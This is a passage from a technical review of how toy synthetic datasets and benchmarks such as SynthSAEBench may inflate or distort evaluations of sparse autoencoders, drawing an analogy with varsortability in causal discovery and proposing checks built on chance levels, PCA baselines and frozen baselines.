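The poor recovery of rare features on toy data is thus probably a real weakness of SAEs. The simulators differ from the measurements in more specific ways, first in their most frequent features. If the variance contributed by each of 3,200 features were proportional to 1/rank, the top 1% of features would contribute 47% of the variance and the top 10% would contribute 73%. In the data of Korznikov and colleagues, the shares are 9% and 63%. This calculation extends the power law beyond the middle range where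 Peter and Søgaard found it. The generator also has no feature that fires in more than 6.3% of samples, whereas *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies latents in Gemma 2 2B that fire on more than 10% of tokens, and argues that they are meaningful.

The shape of the tail also varies between simulators. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, built synthetic data to resemble language. Feature frequency falls roughly as 1/rank for the first 40,000 ranks and then as rank⁻³⁰, at which point a 10% increase in rank makes a feature about 17 times rarer. They trained three SAEs on the same data and checked which features reappeared. Frequency was only weakly related to reproducibility with 80 to 160 latents, but with 1,000 latents, more frequent features were clearly more reproducible. Toy tests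 with small SAEs can therefore miss an effect of frequency that appears in larger ones.

Toy data differs most clearly from language models in feature magnitude. Korznikov and colleagues and Wang and colleagues give all features the same magnitude distribution, and in SynthSAEBench the average magnitude only falls from 5 to 4 between the most and least frequent features. A feature's contribution in these datasets therefore depends almost entirely on its frequency. When Peter and Søgaard shrank a trained SAE, keeping the latents with the highest mean squared activation gave better reconstructions at every size than keeping the most frequent ones. The two rankings would be identical if all latents had the same magnitudes, so magnitudes must vary enough to affect reconstruction. A method that works well on toy data because frequent features also contribute the most could do worse on a language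 model, where a rare feature may be strong and a common one weak, but none of these papers tests this.

All these measurements share a limitation because they come from SAEs that minimize squared error. Ayonrinde suggests that latents which respond strongly early in training receive more of the training signal, become more useful, and then fire on more of the data. Training could therefore make the latents' frequencies more unequal than those of the underlying features. Word counts provide evidence that doesn't depend on SAEs. The frequency of English words falls approximately as 1/(rank + 2.7), so if features correspond to concepts that people name, their frequencies should be heavy-tailed too. Word counts give no information about magnitudes.

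## Sparsity, hierarchy and geometry in toy superposition data

All SAE types minimize squared error, so a feature's contribution to the variance matters to each of them. Other regularities of toy data could favor one type over another. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that every type rests on an assumption about how a network arranges its concepts, and misses concepts that do not fit it. They derive each assumption from the region of activation space in which a latent is active:

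| SAE type | Where a latent is active | Assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| TopK | In pyramids with their tips at the origin | Concepts differ in angle, and all have the same number of dimensions |

An SAE can therefore score well on toy data because the generator happens to meet its assumption. That score would be misleading if language models arrange their concepts differently.

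### Giving the SAE the true L0

In toy experiments, researchers usually set the SAE's L0 to match the generator's. Korznikov and colleagues did this in their test with equally frequent features, and TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also had the correct L0 of 20 but recovered almost no features, despite an explained variance of about 0.67. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

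The correct L0 is therefore not enough. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit of 20 latents per sample, which leaves less room for other ways of reconstructing the data. The limit suits this generator well, because about two thirds of the samples have between 16 and 24 active features. But BatchTopK, which can vary the number of latents per sample, should suit it at least as well. The researchers did not train TopK with a wrong L0 on these data, so it is unclear how much TopK gained from the right one.

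Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) varied the SAE's L0 on an easier toy dataset with 50 features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed several features, though many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, all the latents were affected. In a smaller model with a true L0 of 2, an L0 of 1.8 was already low enough for latents to mix features that tend to fire together.

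A small calculation shows why a low L0 causes latents to mix features. Suppose two features at right angles both have magnitude 1, and the SAE may use only one latent per sample. The second feature is active in 20% of the samples where the first is. A latent that points along the first feature misses the second whenever both are active, so its average squared error over samples containing the first feature is 0.2. Tilting the latent 13 degrees toward the second feature lowers this error to 0.15, so the SAE reconstructs better with a latent that mixes the two features.

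Nobody knows the true L0 for a language model, so a score measured at the true value is better than users can expect. NOTEARS gets a similar advantage from its threshold of 0.3. The SynthSAEBench experiments avoid part of this problem because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried L0 values from 15 to 45 on data with a true L0 of 34.

Toy generators also give every feature exactly one dimension, as TopK assumes. Hindupur and colleagues instead simulated five concepts as clusters of points in a 128-dimensional space, with similar total variance but 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK used the same number of latents for each concept, and its error on a concept fell below 20% of that concept's variance only when k exceeded the concept's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for the higher-dimensional concepts and stayed below 20% in nearly all settings. Toy data with only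 one-dimensional features cannot reveal this weakness of TopK. It could matter in language models, where some concepts, such as the days of the week, seem to occupy a two-dimensional plane.

### Hierarchy and frequency

Many concepts are special cases of others. For example, every comma is a punctuation mark, so a "comma" feature should fire only when the "punctuation" feature does. SAEs handle such pairs badly. Suppose the parent and child directions are at right angles and both have magnitude 1. A faithful SAE uses two latents for a comma, with activations that sum to 2. An SAE with a single latent halfway between the two directions reconstructs the comma equally well with an activation of 1.41. This lowers both the L0 and the sparsity penalty, so the SAE tends to learn a comma latent that includes punctuation and a punctuation latent that does not fire on commas. Researchers call this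 feature absorption.

Matryoshka SAEs are meant to prevent feature absorption. Their first few latents have to reconstruct the data without the others, so a punctuation latent among them has to fire on commas too. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested this on a tree of features in 20 dimensions, in which children fire only with their parents. An ordinary SAE absorbed the parents, while the Matryoshka SAE learned both parents and children.

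When a generator makes a child feature imply its parent, the parent is always at least as frequent as the child, so a method can put the general features first by sorting related features by frequency. Matryoshka SAEs favor frequent features in their early latents, which are then also the general ones. This pattern holds in any data where the child implies the parent, so it is not an artifact. A simulator would introduce an artifact if it also made general features more frequent than specific ones in other families. Marsupials are a broader category than dogs, for example, but most text mentions dogs more often.

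Evidence from small hierarchical datasets is hard to interpret because the best-performing method changes with the dataset, and each new method did best on the toy data its own designers used. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced the matching-pursuit SAE, which selects its latents one at a time, and adapted the Matryoshka toy code to test it. According to a summary in *Tree SAE* (2026), the new SAE learned a hierarchy whose features were correlated both within and between levels, while Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs could not fully reconstruct the data.

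### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench as a common test to replace these small datasets. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and produces data as follows:

1. Draw a random unit direction for each feature, then adjust the directions for 100 steps to reduce their overlaps.
2. Give the features unequal frequencies, which fall roughly with the square root of their rank, and average magnitudes between 5 and 4.
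3. For each sample, draw one random number per feature, with weak correlations between features, and switch on every feature whose number exceeds a threshold set by its frequency.
4. Switch off children whose parents are off, and keep at most one child per parent. Scale each remaining child's magnitude with its parent's.
5. Add up the active directions times their magnitudes, plus a small constant vector.

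The hierarchy consists of 128 trees with four children per parent and three levels below the root. It covers 10,880 features, and the other 5,504 have no parent or children. Step 4 would make child features fire less often than intended, so the simulator raises their initial firing probability.

The researchers trained five SAE types with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples, with five runs per setting. One score pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. The other treats each latent as a detector of its closest feature and computes F1. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores despite poor reconstruction, while matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor latents. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were in between and almost equal. Even the best F1, about 0.88, was well below the 0.97 of simple linear classifiers trained on the true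 labels of the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contain information that the SAEs missed.

The feature frequencies in SynthSAEBench may favor Matryoshka SAEs more than a hierarchy alone requires. The simulator fills the trees level by level ("breadth-first") in order of decreasing frequency. If it does this for all trees at once, the 128 most frequent features are the roots, the next 512 are their children, and so on, so general features are more frequent than specific ones across the whole dataset. The Matryoshka SAEs in the experiment had to reconstruct the data from their first 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, so the first group had as many latents as there are roots. This match could be a coincidence, since these sizes are all powers of two.

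Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the depth of the trees, the firing frequencies, the correlations and the spread of the magnitudes, and Matryoshka SAEs generally kept their lead. In one exception, standard SAEs with an L1 penalty matched the true directions best when magnitudes varied widely. The test with deeper trees also had 128 roots, and none of the tests changed which trees had the frequent features. Shuffling the frequencies between trees, while keeping each parent at least as frequent as its children, would show whether the lead depends on which trees have them.

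Matryoshka SAEs also do well on SAEBench, a set of tests on real language models, even though they reconstruct poorly there. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take such parallels as evidence that their results transfer. This parallel is a good reason to doubt that the lead is only an artifact of the simulation, although SAEBench scores are noisy.

A replication casts more doubt on the ranking. Korznikov and colleagues ran four SAE types on SynthSAEBench with the training settings of their own synthetic experiment. They measured recovery by the average highest cosine similarity, as Conjecture's researchers had done:

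| SAE type | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Recovery, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Recovery, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

TopK, which the original experiments did not include, did best, and Matryoshka came last. The two papers use different recovery scores and training settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had modified the training of Matryoshka SAEs to reduce the number of latents that almost never fire, which helped most at low L0. These differences may explain the reversal, but neither paper tests this. The ranking of SAE types can therefore differ between studies that use the same simulator.

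All four types did better with an L0 of 100 than with 20, although 20 is closer to the true value of 34. This fits the finding in *Sparse but Wrong* that setting L0 too low does more damage than setting it too high.

### Random directions and noise-free sums

The toy generator and the SAE decoder both sum directions multiplied by magnitudes. Neither Korznikov and colleagues nor Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add noise to that sum, so an SAE with enough latents could in principle represent the data exactly. Testing linear causal discovery methods on linear data is similar.

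The geometry also suits the usual encoder, which detects a feature from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. This works if interference from other features is small compared with the feature's own magnitude. SynthSAEBench activations have an average length of 28 in 768 dimensions, so their projection on a random direction is typically about 28/√768, or 1. Features have magnitudes of 4 to 5, so they are easy to distinguish from the interference. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, the interference is about half the size of a typical feature, which makes detection much harder even though the generator uses the same formula.

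Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend the amount of overlap between their simulated features. On average, a feature's highest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature is 0.15, which they estimate is what a billion random features would produce in about 2,000 dimensions, roughly the width of Gemma 2 2B. The estimate assumes that real features point in random directions and number about a billion, though Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the true number.

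Hindupur and colleagues showed that the usual encoder can fail on data with a different geometry. They placed clusters of points in a plane at different distances from the origin, and no straight line could separate the clusters near the origin from the others. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached an F1 of 1 on a cluster that a line could separate, but stayed below 0.5 on one that a line could not. SpaDE, which the researchers designed, scored 1 on both because its latents respond to distance from a learned point.

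SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, and the clusters are designed to meet that assumption, so its win on these data is another case of a method tested on data that suit it. It also did better than the other types on activations from a small transformer and a vision model, which is stronger evidence. Unlike in superposition data, each point in the clusters belongs to only one concept.

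*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) makes a related distinction between treating a concept as a direction, as most SAEs do, and treating it as a set of points. The choice determines what it means to recover a concept. If a concept is a curve or a surface, a set of latents could cover it without any one of them being the right direction. The recovery scores in toy benchmarks assume that a right direction exists.

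#### Matching pursuit

The matching-pursuit SAE has a more flexible encoder. It finds the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder until it has made k selections. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested how interference affects it by varying the number of dimensions in SynthSAEBench from 256 to 1,536 while training every SAE with an L0 of 25. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. As the overlap increased, explained variance fell for the other SAE types but rose for matching pursuit, even as both measures of its latent quality fell.

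A rough calculation suggests why. Matching pursuit approximates a random vector in 25 steps, choosing from 4,096 random directions unrelated to any feature. In 1,536 dimensions, the best direction at each step removes about 1% of the remaining squared length, so 25 steps remove about a fifth. In 256 dimensions, each step removes more than 5%, and 25 steps remove about three quarters. When there are many latents relative to the number of dimensions, some latent always partly fits the remainder, and the procedure keeps using it whether or not the matching feature is present.

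The researchers conclude that matching pursuit overfits the interference. On language models, it also reconstructs well but scores poorly on SAEBench, so the toy result seems to carry over. The problem was visible in the toy data because the correct answer was known. A benchmark that reported only explained variance would have ranked matching pursuit first.

### Compressed computation

Overlap between random directions also inflated a published toy result on a different problem. A network computes in superposition when it computes more non-linear functions than it has neurons. In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a toy model that appeared to do this by computing 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. Each input was usually zero and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1. A network that computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average squared error of 1/12, or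 0.083, per active input. The trained model reached about 0.06.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, which first appeared as a post in June 2025, traces this advantage to the training targets. The model stores its inputs along random directions that are not quite orthogonal, and a connection that bypasses the neurons carries them to the output. Each output therefore receives a small amount of the other 99 inputs. For the neurons, this has the same effect as adding an unintended term to the targets, a fixed "mixing matrix" multiplied by the inputs. The neurons can lower the error by fitting that term instead of computing more functions.

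The researchers separated the two parts of the task and varied the size of the mixing matrix. The advantage vanished without the matrix and grew with its size, at least while the matrix was small. When they switched a network trained with the mixing matrix to clean targets and kept training, its error immediately rose to the level of the simple baseline or higher. The directions the neurons used also lay mostly in the space spanned by the matrix's top 50 eigenvectors.

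An untrained network constructed from the mixing matrix alone beat earlier baselines. Its error varied with sparsity in a similar way to the trained model's, although it did not perform as well. Like sortnregress, it uses only the unintended information and still gets some of the advantage.

This is the clearest measured parallel to varsortability among the toy models discussed here. But it involves training targets rather than feature recovery, and no SAE, so it does not establish that SAE benchmarks have a similar flaw. SAE benchmarks also contain this overlap, where it is an intended part of the problem.

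### Chance levels of recovery scores

A recovery score can also look good because random directions do better than zero. The squared cosine between two random unit vectors in D dimensions follows a Beta(1/2, (D − 1)/2) distribution. If F is its cumulative distribution function, then the highest absolute cosine between a feature and N random latents stays below c with probability

F(c²)ᴺ

For 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, the average highest value is about 0.36. It is 0.35 if negative cosines do not count, as in Korznikov and colleagues' score. An untrained SAE would therefore have an average recovery of 0.35 on their data. The table gives the same figure for other sizes:

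| Random latents | Dimensions | Average highest cosine with a feature |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 100 | 0.35 |
| 25,600 | 100 | 0.39 |
| 4,096 | 768 | 0.13 |
| 73,728 | 2,304 | 0.09 |

The last row matches the size of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B. The number of dimensions matters much more than the number of latents, so a cosine of 0.35 is at chance level in the small toy model but far above chance in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also give an approximation, √(ln N / D), but it is too low at these sizes. It gives 0.28 for the first row and 0.11 for the overlap between SynthSAEBench features, where they report 0.15.

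Chance levels matter most for averages. An average cosine of 0.5 on the 100-dimensional data is less than a quarter of the way from chance (0.35) to a perfect score of 1. In SynthSAEBench, chance is about 0.15 for the score that pairs each latent with a different feature, so an average of 0.5 is further above chance there.

Chance contributes almost nothing to scores that count matches above a high threshold. The probability that any of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions has a cosine above 0.8 with a given feature is less than one in a billion billion, so BatchTopK did not match its three features by luck. These matches would not have been visible in an average score, because an SAE that matches three features and leaves the other 3,197 at chance still scores 0.35.

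## Checking a feature-recovery benchmark for such patterns

Reisach and colleagues exposed the variance pattern in four steps. They defined an index for it (varsortability), built a baseline that uses little besides the pattern (sortnregress), reran the tests on standardized data, and asked researchers to report the index with every benchmark. The proposal below adapts these steps to SAEs and feature recovery. No published study appears to have run all of it, though several have run parts.

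### A proposed check for a toy generator

The heavy-tailed generator of Korznikov and colleagues, whose 3,200 features all share one magnitude distribution, is a convenient test case. The check would go like this:

1. Compute an index. For each feature, calculate its contribution to the variance, sᵢ, and note whether the SAE recovered it, for example with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Then pick a recovered feature i and a missed feature j at random. The index is P(sᵢ > sⱼ) + ½P(sᵢ = sⱼ), the probability that the recovered one contributes more, with ties counting one half.
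2. Run a cheap method that uses only variance. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most and ignores sparsity. Score its directions in the same way as the SAE's.
3. Equalize the contributions and rerun. Setting every frequency to 20/3,200 = 0.00625 does this and keeps the average number of active features at 20.
4. Report the index, the PCA score and the score on equalized data next to the original score.

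Suppose five features contribute 0.05, 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.001, and an SAE recovers the first, second and fourth. Pairing each recovered feature with each missed one gives six pairs. The recovered feature contributes more in five of them, so the index is 5/6, or about 0.83. As with varsortability, 1 means perfect agreement and 0.5 is chance.

Unlike varsortability, the index depends on the method as well as the data. A high index can be appropriate, because an SAE with too few latents should find the largest contributors first. It is a warning sign when equalizing the contributions also lowers the score or changes the ranking of SAE types.

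PCA should recover almost nothing from the data of Korznikov and colleagues, because the variance along the most frequent feature's direction is only about 1.3 times the average. In SynthSAEBench, the most frequent feature fires in up to 40% of samples with a magnitude of about 5, so it contributes a variance of about 6, compared with about 1 along an average direction. There, PCA should roughly locate a few of the most frequent features, probably mixed with their child features. A PCA baseline is therefore more important for SynthSAEBench, although PCA can never return more directions than there are dimensions.

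Equalizing the frequencies in step 3 also changes the difficulty of the problem. The most common features would fire once in 160 samples instead of once in 16. One could instead keep the frequencies and strengthen the rare features until all contributions match, but the rarest feature would then need 141 times the magnitude of the most common one.

Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, designed a milder alternative. They simulated 1,024 features in 256 dimensions, in four equal groups that combine two frequencies with two magnitudes:

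| Group | Fires in | Typical magnitude | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, strong | 20% of samples | 1 | 0.2 |
| Rare, strong | 2% | 1 | 0.02 |
| Frequent, weak | 20% | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| Rare, weak | 2% | 0.2 | 0.0008 |

The last column follows from the other two. (The paper lists a magnitude of 0.2 for the frequent, strong group, probably by mistake, since that would make it identical to the frequent, weak one.) The two middle groups separate frequency from contribution. An SAE that favors high-contribution features should find the rare, strong ones first, while one that favors frequent features should find the frequent, weak ones first. Oozeer and colleagues planned to measure recovery in each group but had not yet done so, because their new SAE type trained poorly on these data.

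The SynthSAEBench software has a setting for constant frequencies, but it cannot be used with the benchmark's hierarchy, because four children that never fire together cannot each fire as often as their parent. A designer would have to either remove the hierarchy or equalize frequencies only within each level. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead multiplied all frequencies by a common factor, which leaves the features' order by contribution almost unchanged.

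### Studies that cover part of the check

Korznikov and colleagues effectively ran step 3 by training the same four SAE types on data with equal and with unequal frequencies. TopK scored higher on the equal data, so inequality did not inflate its score. The other three types recovered almost nothing unless the frequencies were unequal. Their scores, though low, therefore depend on the inequality, and their index would be close to 1.

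Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, varied the inequality in feature frequencies more systematically. Their generator has 768 dimensions, about 60 active features per sample, and the same magnitude distribution for all features. They combined four feature counts, from 3,072 to 12,288, with four frequency distributions, from equal to proportional to 1/rank. Six existing SAE types generally recovered features well when there were few features with fairly equal frequencies, but recovery fell sharply as the number of features and the inequality grew. Unequal frequencies tended to lower scores here too.

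The number of features mattered even when all frequencies were equal. TopK's average cosine similarity with the true directions fell from 0.98 with 3,072 features to 0.18 with 12,288, close to the chance level of about 0.14. A ReLU SAE's similarity fell from 0.98 to 0.37. TopK had recovered nearly every feature in the equal-frequency data of Korznikov and colleagues, but its success there is little evidence that it would succeed on data from other generators. Choi and colleagues consider it unclear which of their 16 settings best resembles real activations.

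They also proposed a method that drops the encoder and solves a separate optimization problem for each sample to find the active features. It recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings. The score hardly changed as the frequencies became less equal, which is the kind of result to look for in step 3. But all 16 settings have independent features and random directions, so the result does not cover hierarchical or correlated features.

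*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports recovery separately for five feature groups, divided by frequency, on data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. This breakdown shows where a method fails and would be easy to add to any benchmark. The paper also improved the competing SAEs substantially through training changes such as resampling inactive latents. A comparison after equalization should therefore retune every method, as researchers did for DYNOTEARS after standardizing time series.

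### Frozen baselines on language models

On language models nobody can compute the index, because nobody knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues instead asked how well an SAE scores if it cannot learn one of its parts. They trained three such baselines:

- Frozen Decoder keeps its decoder directions at their random starting values.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity with its starting value stays at 0.8 or more.
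- Frozen Encoder keeps the encoder weights random and learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They trained these and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, using activations from Gemma 2 2B and from Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. Besides explained variance, they used three common measures of quality. To measure interpretability, a language model describes a latent from the text that activates it, and a second one uses the description to predict which other passages activate it. Sparse probing tests whether the single most relevant latent can identify a concept such as sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing changes latents to alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts about Paris stay the same.

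The paper's headline is that the baselines match trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. All three comparisons come from Gemma 2 2B. The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Gemma: explained variance | Gemma: probing | Gemma: editing | Llama: explained variance | Llama: probing | Llama: editing |
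|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

No single baseline on Gemma matches the trained SAE on every metric. The headline probing figure comes from Frozen Decoder, which did much worse at editing. The interpretability and editing figures come from Soft-Frozen Decoder, which did worse at probing. In 30 comparisons across models, layers and baselines, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. The interpretability result comes from a single run with 200 latents per SAE.

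The word "random" also needs care, because a direction whose cosine similarity with its starting value is 0.8 can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any feature at right angles to that starting value. By chance, the best match in an SAE of this size would have a similarity of about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a Soft-Frozen Decoder has practically no chance of representing a given feature exactly, but this leaves room for a lot of partial learning. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting value from 0.8 to 0.95, the possible similarity to such a feature fell to about 0.31. Probing scores fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing scores from 0.73 to 0.68.

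Frozen Decoder is a stricter control for directions, but its encoder still learns, which matters because some tests never use the decoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, by David Chanin, compares a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B with two damaged versions, one with its decoder directions shuffled between latents and one with random weights and a threshold that gives it the same L0.

| SAE | Sparse probing, five latents | Interpretability | Causal editing |
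|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Random weights, same L0 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

Shuffling did not change the probing or interpretability scores, since both depend only on when latents fire. The random SAE scored lower than the trained one on all six benchmarks in the study, though its probing score of 0.74 is high for a network that has learned nothing. The frozen baselines support the narrower conclusion that an SAE can score well on these tests without having learned good decoder directions. That is still a problem for the field, because researchers usually treat those directions as the features.

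Causal editing also has a high floor on some models. On Llama, one JumpReLU version of Frozen Decoder collapsed, with an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance, but it still scored 0.49 on editing. The trained SAE scored 0.53, only 0.04 more than an SAE that reconstructs nothing.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE type, with the same data, settings and metrics, and examining the gap on each metric separately. This is similar to the advice to run sortnregress on every causal benchmark, except that sortnregress detects a clue in the data, while frozen baselines detect a metric on which an SAE can score well without learning.

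### Testing the metrics against a known answer

In his May 2026 study, Chanin also tested six SAEBench metrics directly. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each on SynthSAEBench, covering five types and seven L0 levels, and built synthetic versions of the language-model tests. For example, a probing task is to predict whether a certain feature, or a combination of two or three, is active. He then checked whether SAEs with better scores had also recovered the true directions better.

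This was possible for three of the six metrics. The design cannot check interpretability, which needs real text, or causal editing, which needs a real language model. These are the two metrics on which Soft-Frozen Decoder came closest to trained SAEs on Gemma. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and recovery, which is measured by pairing each latent with a different true feature. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting the latents for one concept removes a probe's bias, and targeted probe perturbation tests whether deleting a concept's latents harms only the probe for that concept.

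| Metric | Few latents | Many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | +0.70 (1 latent) | +0.49 (16) |
| Sparse probing, combinations | +0.48 (1) | +0.87 (16) |
| Targeted probe perturbation | −0.03 (10) | +0.60 (500) |
| Spurious correlation removal | +0.65 (10) | −0.64 (500) |

Sparse probing did best, but its scores saturate near the maximum. With 16 latents, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Spurious correlation removal did worst. Even at its usual setting of 10 latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a "perfect" SAE that Chanin built from the true features.

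He also repeated the test with three other simulator settings. For spurious correlation removal with 10 latents, the correlation was +0.30 with all firing frequencies halved, −0.10 with all of them raised by half, and +0.90 with magnitudes that varied 2.5 times as much. Each figure is imprecise because it comes from only five trained SAEs, but a range this wide suggests that the simulator's settings can determine whether a metric looks valid. Among published tests of metrics, this is the closest to step 3, but it rescales every frequency by the same factor, so it does not test what happens when rare and common features become equally common.

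Noise is a separate problem. Chanin scored one public SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated that two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 on single-latent probing, or 0.016 on interpretability with 1,000 latents, for the gap to be reliable. Many published improvements are about this size. In a panel of 12 similar Matryoshka SAEs, only seven of 34 scores distinguished the four variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

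The study assumes that SynthSAEBench, which Chanin co-designed, is a fair test of the metrics. He lists the use of only one synthetic model as a limitation. The results against spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation don't depend entirely on the simulator, because with 500 latents both scores also fell during training on Gemma 2 2B.

### The lower-bound defence

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test, in which failure is decisive but success does not prove that an SAE works on real models. When SAEs fail on language models, the reason could be that activations are not really sparse sums of directions. SynthSAEBench builds that assumption in, so it cannot explain why no type of SAE recovered the benchmark's features perfectly. Researchers should therefore use the benchmark to develop and diagnose SAEs, then validate the promising ones on language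 models.

Using a benchmark only to rule methods out is a good answer to the worry about inflated scores, because such a test does little harm if it is too easy. Reisach and colleagues criticized the practice of taking high scores as evidence that a method finds causes.

We can infer from a method's failure on a simulator that it will fail on real models only if the simulator is easier in every respect that matters, which is not obvious for SynthSAEBench. The SynthSAEBench paper estimates that the benchmark's features overlap more than trillions of features would at the width of a modern language model. An SAE type that fails because of this overlap could do better on a wide model. Causal discovery has a precedent for misleading failures. GOLEM-NV did badly on raw simulated data and improved when Reisach and colleagues standardized the data.

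Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also go beyond the lower-bound claim when they write that performance on their benchmark transfers to real models. They base this on five parallels, such as the good latents and poor reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs. Researchers already knew of these findings in real models, so the parallels are weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be. They are weaker still because Korznikov and colleagues found that Matryoshka ranked last on the same simulator. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are more cautious in their list of limitations, where they note that nobody knows the right number of features or the right amount of correlation, hierarchy and overlap, and that real networks may contain phenomena no one has thought to simulate.

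### Where the analogy with causal discovery breaks

Sorting variables by variance can directly produce a causal order, because a causal order is a ranking. In feature recovery, the answer is a set of directions, which even an accurate list of each feature's contribution does not contain. Unequal contributions can only affect which features a method finds and how easily it finds them, so scale alone is unlikely to cause a leak as complete as varsortability.

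Features are also not separate columns in a table, so only someone who knows the true directions can sort or equalize them. This limits the harm, since an SAE does not receive each feature's contribution directly, but it also means that users cannot run the check unless the benchmark's designer releases the generator.

The most serious difference is in checking the third condition for a misleading benchmark, that real data lack the pattern. Causal discovery has limited evidence on this, from immune cells, rivers and laboratory devices whose causal graphs researchers trust. Language models have no such reference. The nearest substitutes are networks trained on Othello or chess, for which other researchers have compared SAE latents with the known state of the board. Even these networks may represent the board differently from how researchers describe it.

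Choi and colleagues found another possible substitute, which is agreement between separate training runs. In their synthetic data, SAEs that learned more similar directions across runs also recovered the true features better, with a correlation of 0.90 across methods and settings. Researchers can also measure this agreement on a language model. But agreement does not establish that the directions are right, because a method can make the same mistake every time. For example, PCA returns the same directions on every run over the same data, even on the equal-frequency data, where its directions match almost none of the features.
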